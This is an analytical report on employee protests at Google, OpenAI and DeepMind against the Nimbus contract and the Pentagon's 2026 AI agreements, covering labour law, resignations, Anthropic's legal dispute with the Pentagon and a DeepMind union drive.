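About 5 per cent of DeepMind's staff signed the letter, roughly the same share of Google's workforce that signed the Maven letter. The Maven letter helped to end that contract, but the DeepMind letter had no effect on Nimbus. Because the level of support was similar, the terms of Nimbus and Google's changed attitude to military customers probably explain the different outcomes.

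### What US labour law protects

American employers may generally dismiss workers for any reason that no statute forbids. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", and another section bars employers from punishing them for doing so. Lawyers call such action protected concerted activity. The sit-ins were plainly concerted, but whether the law protected them depends on what the protesters wanted, what they said about Google and where they held the sit-ins.

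The leading case on aims is *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). A Texas paper company had stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter on its premises. The newsletter criticised, among other things, a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court sided with the employees, holding that workers may try to improve their position as employees through politics as well as by bargaining with their own employer. But it accepted that some causes are too remote from that position to be protected.

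US labour law probably does not protect protests over an employer's choice of customers. Silbermann, writing about earlier tech protests on the labour-law blog OnLabor, concludes that campaigns over the social effects of a company's business are almost certainly unprotected, and that an employer need not bargain over them either. John Logan, a labour scholar quoted by Alba and Love, thinks there is an argument for protection, because tech workers are unlike other workers and control over how their product is used may be a key issue in their jobs. The NLRB's lawyers have taken a similar view at least once. In 2021 they were prosecuting Google over claims that it had fired staff for protesting against its work for the US border agency (Fortune, 2021). One of the dismissed employees, Laurence Berland, reached a private settlement, which set no precedent.

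The sit-ins had more than one aim, which helps the workers' legal case. According to Courthouse News' *Google employees claim they were unlawfully fired after Palestine demonstration* (2025), the Sunnyvale protesters also demanded an end to the intimidation of Arab, Palestinian and Muslim staff and attention to the contract's effects on employees' mental health. Harassment at work counts as a working condition, so a protest about it would pass the *Eastex* test, whereas a protest only about Nimbus would probably fail. Google could argue that the protesters added the second aim to protect the first, but the leak of Muslim colleagues' personal details a month earlier gave them a real grievance.

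Workers with a legitimate aim can still lose protection by attacking the employer's product. In the *Jefferson Standard* case (1953), technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets during a contract dispute that called its programmes poor but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. Protection in later cases has depended on whether the audience can see the link with a labour dispute, and whether the statements are reckless or maliciously false. The New York banner, "No tech for genocide", looks much like those leaflets. A banner in Kurian's office that read "end worker retaliation" made the link to a labour dispute clearer. Catherine Fisk, a professor of employment law at Berkeley, told KQED before the sit-ins that Google might lawfully forbid staff to accuse it of immorality while on its payroll, even if they remained free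 to condemn a war.

The workers' legal case is weakest on the occupation itself. In 1937 employees of Fansteel, a metals company in Illinois, seized two of its buildings and held them for nine days. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that the company could dismiss them, even though it had broken the law by refusing to bargain with their union. Playing Uno in a common area is far milder than seizing a factory, and the NLRB has since tolerated some short, peaceful stoppages on an employer's premises. In *Quietflex* (2005), however, it sided with a company that dismissed workers who had spent 12 hours in its car park. The nine people arrested at Google had refused repeated requests to leave, so they would probably lose on this point whatever their aims.

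*Fansteel* does not justify dismissing workers who left when told to or never went in. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *Burnup & Sims*, an employer that dismisses someone for misconduct during a protected protest breaks the law if the misconduct never happened, even if the employer honestly believed it did. The bystanders would still have to show that the protest was protected.

On 29 April 2024, dismissed workers filed a charge with the NLRB, seeking their jobs back, lost pay and a promise from Google not to retaliate against lawful protest. The matching docket entry, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), still listed the case as open in April 2025 and showed no documents after the charge. It is unclear what the agency has done since then.

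State law may offer a better route. Fisk pointed out that most companies read California's labour code as protecting employees' political activity, which almost certainly covers saying that American firms should not sell to Israel. The few court decisions on it are mixed. In April 2025 nine former employees brought a class action in California on behalf of everyone Google had dismissed over the protests, arguing that the company had violated several state laws. Neither route would help an engineer who simply declined the work. Fisk said employees have no right to refuse a project unless they have negotiated one. The nine engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018 depended on Google's tolerance.

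### Google's other countermeasures

Google responded to organising by restricting internal discussion as well as dismissing staff. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, reports that the company has closed internal mailing lists and forums. After the sit-ins, moderators locked some discussions of the Middle East on the remaining forums, saying that earlier ones had become too heated. Google's staff guidelines also discourage "a raging debate over politics" during the working day. A number of employees wrote after the demonstration that the subject did not belong at work. But campaigns start in these forums. Most Google staff first learned of Maven from questions on internal message boards, whereas Zelda Montes, a YouTube engineer who joined in 2022, had not heard of Nimbus until late 2023.

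Google's methods of dealing with worker organising predate Nimbus. By 2019 it had hired IRI Consultants, a firm known for opposing unions. In December 2020 the US National Labor Relations Board accused the company of illegally spying on several workers involved in organising and then dismissing two of them, according to Fortune (2020). Google said they had broken its data-security rules.

### Nimbus in late 2026

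The campaign has won no publicly known change to the contract. When asked about Nimbus in October 2025, Google replied, "Nothing has changed". The deal is still in its first seven-year term, which should end in 2028 unless Israel extends it. Google dropped the weapons and surveillance pledges that the DeepMind signers relied on nine months after their letter, and in May 2026 DeepMind workers who voted to unionise were still demanding an end to Israeli military use of Google's AI (Fortune (2026)).

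Military use has meanwhile grown. ynetnews' *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* reports that after the Hamas attack of October 2023, Google staff worked to give Israel's defence establishment access to Vertex, Google's platform for building AI applications. The defence ministry warned that it would turn to Amazon if Google was slow. Because one supplier can replace the other, staff at one company could not stop the supply even if their employer met all their demands.

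In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the war, to analyse them with Amazon's facial-recognition service. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the army used the service to look for hostages as well as suspects. It is unclear whether the army bought the service through Nimbus. The army would not discuss its contracts, and Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. Similar revelations led Microsoft to open an inquiry. Campaigners who had questioned both Nimbus suppliers complained in *Google and Amazon* that, more than a year and a half later, neither had taken meaningful action.

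### The cost of the sit-ins

An obvious criticism of the sit-ins is that they led to the dismissal of the campaign's organisers, who could then no longer speak at staff meetings, recruit colleagues or see what the company was building. The Maven campaign won with a petition, resignations and a quiet refusal of work, and gave Google's managers no trespass to point to. The April 2024 occupation gave Google a reason for dismissal unrelated to Israel and made the workers' legal position much worse.

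The organisers reply that milder methods had failed and that no executive had responded to their concerns in three years of campaigning. Montes, one of those arrested, said in *Google worker says the company is 'silencing our voices'* (Kerr, 2024) that the dismissals were a fear tactic and would not work: "Workers are agitated and we're organized." Another dismissed worker said support had risen since the sit-in. Neither is a neutral witness, but the DeepMind letter a month later shows that the dismissals did not silence everyone. Leaks also continued, and some of the most damaging Google and Amazon documents reached The Intercept in 2024 and 2025, after the dismissals.

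The critics are right that the sit-ins led to dismissals, but the comparison with Maven makes the quieter approach look more effective than it is. The DeepMind signers did almost everything the critics would advise and also got nothing. A stronger objection to the sit-ins is that they may have endangered the jobs of people who, unlike those who refused to leave, had not chosen that risk. If the organisers are right that Google also dismissed bystanders, other employees have reason to avoid even a lawful protest.

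## The Pentagon's 2026 AI agreements and the staff who opposed them

The campaigns against Maven, IVAS and Nimbus each opposed a single contract. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon gave all its AI suppliers 180 days to accept any-lawful-use terms, which let a government use an AI model for any lawful purpose, with no binding limits set by the supplier.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, refused to remove two limits from its existing Pentagon contract. The limits excluded mass domestic surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon replied that it planned neither, and that no supplier should decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. But legal experts cited by Nolan say that government agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of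 Americans.

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to concede. When it did not, he designated the company a supply-chain risk, a government label that bars a company's products from some or all defence work. He at first told military contractors to stop using Claude altogether, then limited the ban to their military work.

Anthropic sued in March, and in August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith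 Freehills Kramer.

### Staff at rival companies

Shortly before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. They asked their own executives to hold to the same two red lines.

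The signers were trying to solve a coordination problem. Suppose Google and OpenAI would both prefer to keep the red lines, but neither wants to lose business and anger the government for nothing. Each will then refuse only if it expects the other to refuse. Staff at one company could make its refusal look more likely to executives at the other by publishing their position. More than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees had signed by 27 February, and in early March the total was close to 900, mostly from Google.

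This can work only if the signers were right about the companies' preferences. A company that wants the contract whatever its rivals do has no reason to change its mind when it learns that they may refuse, and may even see a better chance of winning it. Elon Musk's xAI was willing to accept the Pentagon's terms regardless. The signatures also showed what employees wanted, but executives would make the decision. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

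OpenAI said its agreement protected the same red lines, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Staff objected and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The revised text ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned on 7 March, saying surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

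Kalinowski left after the revision, so the resignation did not cause it. The protests inside the company and the boycott happened at the same time, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Belfield's point about firms that need ordinary users' goodwill probably applies, because people could cancel a ChatGPT subscription in a minute. Staff and customers together obtained better wording, but the Pentagon kept its new supplier.

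On 9 March, employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief, a court submission by outsiders to the case, in support of Anthropic. They argued as experts that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Eighteen of them worked at Google DeepMind, and the best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not, even though a DeepMind employee had warned its lawyers that the government could later make the same threat against Google.

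### Google's classified agreement

In late April, news emerged that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Under the agreement, as Nolan describes it, the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human control, and "should not be used" for either. Experts told Nolan that these phrases impose no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

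Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, reads another clause as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, Google cannot rely on a model's built-in refusals to prevent uses that the contract allows. Bullock found no such clause in OpenAI's agreement, which also seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. But OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and the rest could undermine that guarantee.

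By the time word of the likely deal leaked, close to 600 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that the number had reached about a thousand, which is about a quarter of the 2018 total, though the company has grown since. Many staff did not know there was anything to sign, because Google never announced the negotiations or the agreement internally. The researcher said that current models were too large and slow to run inside a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later models.

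### Alex Turner's plan

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* is the most detailed account of the internal campaign, though it gives the view of a single, critical participant.

Turner's campaign began over Google's work for the Department of Homeland Security, which runs US immigration enforcement, rather than the Pentagon. In January 2026 the department's officers shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Hundreds of Google employees petitioned the company over its sales to immigration agencies. Google answered that the agencies were using commercially available cloud services, but the signers objected to Google serving them at all. Turner concluded that another petition would achieve nothing and that Google had learned to withstand sit-ins and strikes.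 The Nimbus dismissals suggest that Turner was right.

The alternative was to rely on a few people Google could not replace. Turner guessed that the company would not much mind losing a hundred research engineers but could not accept losing ten of its stars, or perhaps even one. This is the most extreme form of Belfield's argument about scarce talent. A group of stars would also be vulnerable, because Google could offer some of them large retention bonuses, and the others would not know who would still resign.

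So the plan came to depend on Dean, Google's thirtieth employee and a co-lead of Gemini. In 2018 he had pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking him to oppose the deal, and several senior employees indicated they would back him if he confronted Pichai.

Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It proposed banning mass profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, but allowing uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to advise on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud division, and any delay would be limited to ten days. Pichai could overrule the body, but Google would have to report any such decisions to all its AI staff once a year. Specialists in military and surveillance law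 commented on the draft and, by Turner's account, thought well of it.

The two met for lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the suggestion to run the review body, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. In April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who referred it to two senior policy staff. They passed it to more junior colleagues, who liked it and said an answer would take months, but Google signed its Pentagon agreement within weeks.

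Turner believes Dean could have stopped the agreement, and infers from its lack of binding limits that he never threatened to leave. That inference is a guess. Dean may have pressed Pichai and failed, since Google had just watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic and had reason to fear refusing. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the counterproposal too, so at most it could have given Google grounds for walking away. Unlike a petition, which can survive the loss of any one signer, the plan depended on a single person and would fail if that person declined.

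Outside support was weaker than in 2018, when more than a thousand academics backed the Maven protesters. Turner asked the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to support AI companies against government coercion. Its founder, Stuart Russell, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. He agreed on stage to seek a statement and promised a poll of members, but neither followed.

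Turner left Google on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, also resigned over the agreement, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". Dean left that summer too, but he has not publicly connected his departure with the Pentagon.

The third resignation came in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. She began to question her role when she learned about Nimbus, and she stopped work the day after the Pentagon agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, which went beyond military contracts, she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in present society would "definitely be a net evil".

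Liguori also published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which bars them for life from disparaging the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind is looking to amend this clause, including for people who have already signed it. If it does, one resignation will have achieved more than the thousand signatures did, although the change would affect only the right to criticise the company, not its choice of customers.

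### Google's defence and the limits of its ethics review

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. It says it supports the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and argues that giving the government access to commercial models on standard industry terms is a responsible way to support national security. It can also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar language, and that refusing carries serious legal and business risks, as Anthropic's case shows.

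Hassabis argues that Google has to work with Western democracies if democratic values are to prevail as AI becomes more powerful. He says "nothing's changed" about Google's principles, because the company still asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He also doubts that a formal governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. He had once sought a semi-independent structure for DeepMind, but Pichai refused, and Hassabis decided that personal trust and a role in decisions would achieve more.

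The claim of continuity is partly right. The 2018 AI Principles included a test of benefits against harms, which survives, but they also ruled out weapons and some surveillance in advance. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the removal of those bans. The remaining test is also hard to apply when a customer does not reveal what it is doing. Turner suspects that on classified networks Google installs servers inside a sealed government data centre and sees none of the requests.

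Hassabis's doubts about boards are reasonable, since directors face the same commercial pressure as executives. Turner answers that the seat at the table produced no binding limit in the Pentagon agreement, and that companies need binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but outsiders cannot check this, which is a large part of why Turner objects to relying on trust.

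Staff opinion still seems to have had some effect. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 after a staff protest. A former official said the employees' brief for Anthropic had added to the worry that Google might back out again. The sources were anonymous, but the account is plausible.

Google still signed about six weeks later. Distrust may even have hurt the staff's cause, because a customer who fears that a supplier will withdraw has more reason to insist on terms that deny the supplier a veto. Israeli officials wrote such terms into the Nimbus contract for that reason.

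According to the other report, Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone contest after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal is better evidence that Google still turns down some military work than that the 2026 campaign worked, since nothing public connects the decision with the letters or with Turner's lobbying. If staff deserve credit, it is probably for the earlier protest that produced the AI Principles and gave ethics review a larger role in such decisions. The review could also work because the purpose of a drone contest is clear from the start. Under any-lawful-use terms, Google approves the sale once and doesn't have to submit later uses to its reviewers.

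### The DeepMind union drive

DeepMind's staff in London are trying to negotiate a right to refuse projects, which the Nimbus protesters lacked. In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the laboratory voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, and the CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to management. They want an end to the use of their technology by Israel and the US military, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) also lists demands for an independent ethics oversight body and a right of moral refusal for employees asked to work on certain projects.

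Google told Fortune that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both sides were correct, because only union members had voted, and the 98 per cent figure does not measure support among other staff. On 19 May DeepMind refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this began a period of 20 working days, which the parties could extend, before the unions could seek statutory recognition. Under that procedure, a public body can require an employer to bargain with a union.

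The unions applied to that body, the Central Arbitration Committee, in November. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by the same unions concerning Google UK. That application had not led to a recognised union by May 2026, when Google said neither Google UK nor DeepMind had one.

Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the union, wrote on 1 December of an "upcoming" election among 1,200 employees. The CWU had put the number at over 1,000 in May, and Fortune at around 1,000. If the parties cannot agree on which group of workers the union would represent, the committee will decide. Under its guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, a panel must first decide whether to accept the application, then settle the group, then decide whether a ballot is needed. It can recognise a union without a ballot if more than half of the group are already members. If there is a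 ballot, a majority of those voting is enough. The organisers hope that more than half the office will take part, which would make the result harder to dismiss.

Winning statutory recognition would not by itself give the staff a say over military contracts, because it covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that DeepMind used almost the same words when it turned the unions down in May. According to Steinhorn, management now argues that employees may not bargain over which contracts or technologies they work on.

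Management is right about what the law can force it to discuss, but the same statute lets an employer and a union agree to bargain over other matters, so DeepMind could choose to negotiate a right of refusal. The union would have to persuade it, and the London researchers may have more leverage than most tech workers because they are hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries enough about departures to have avoided layoffs for years. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models, but added that the staff were not close to one. Organisers also think they have to act soon, before DeepMind can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.
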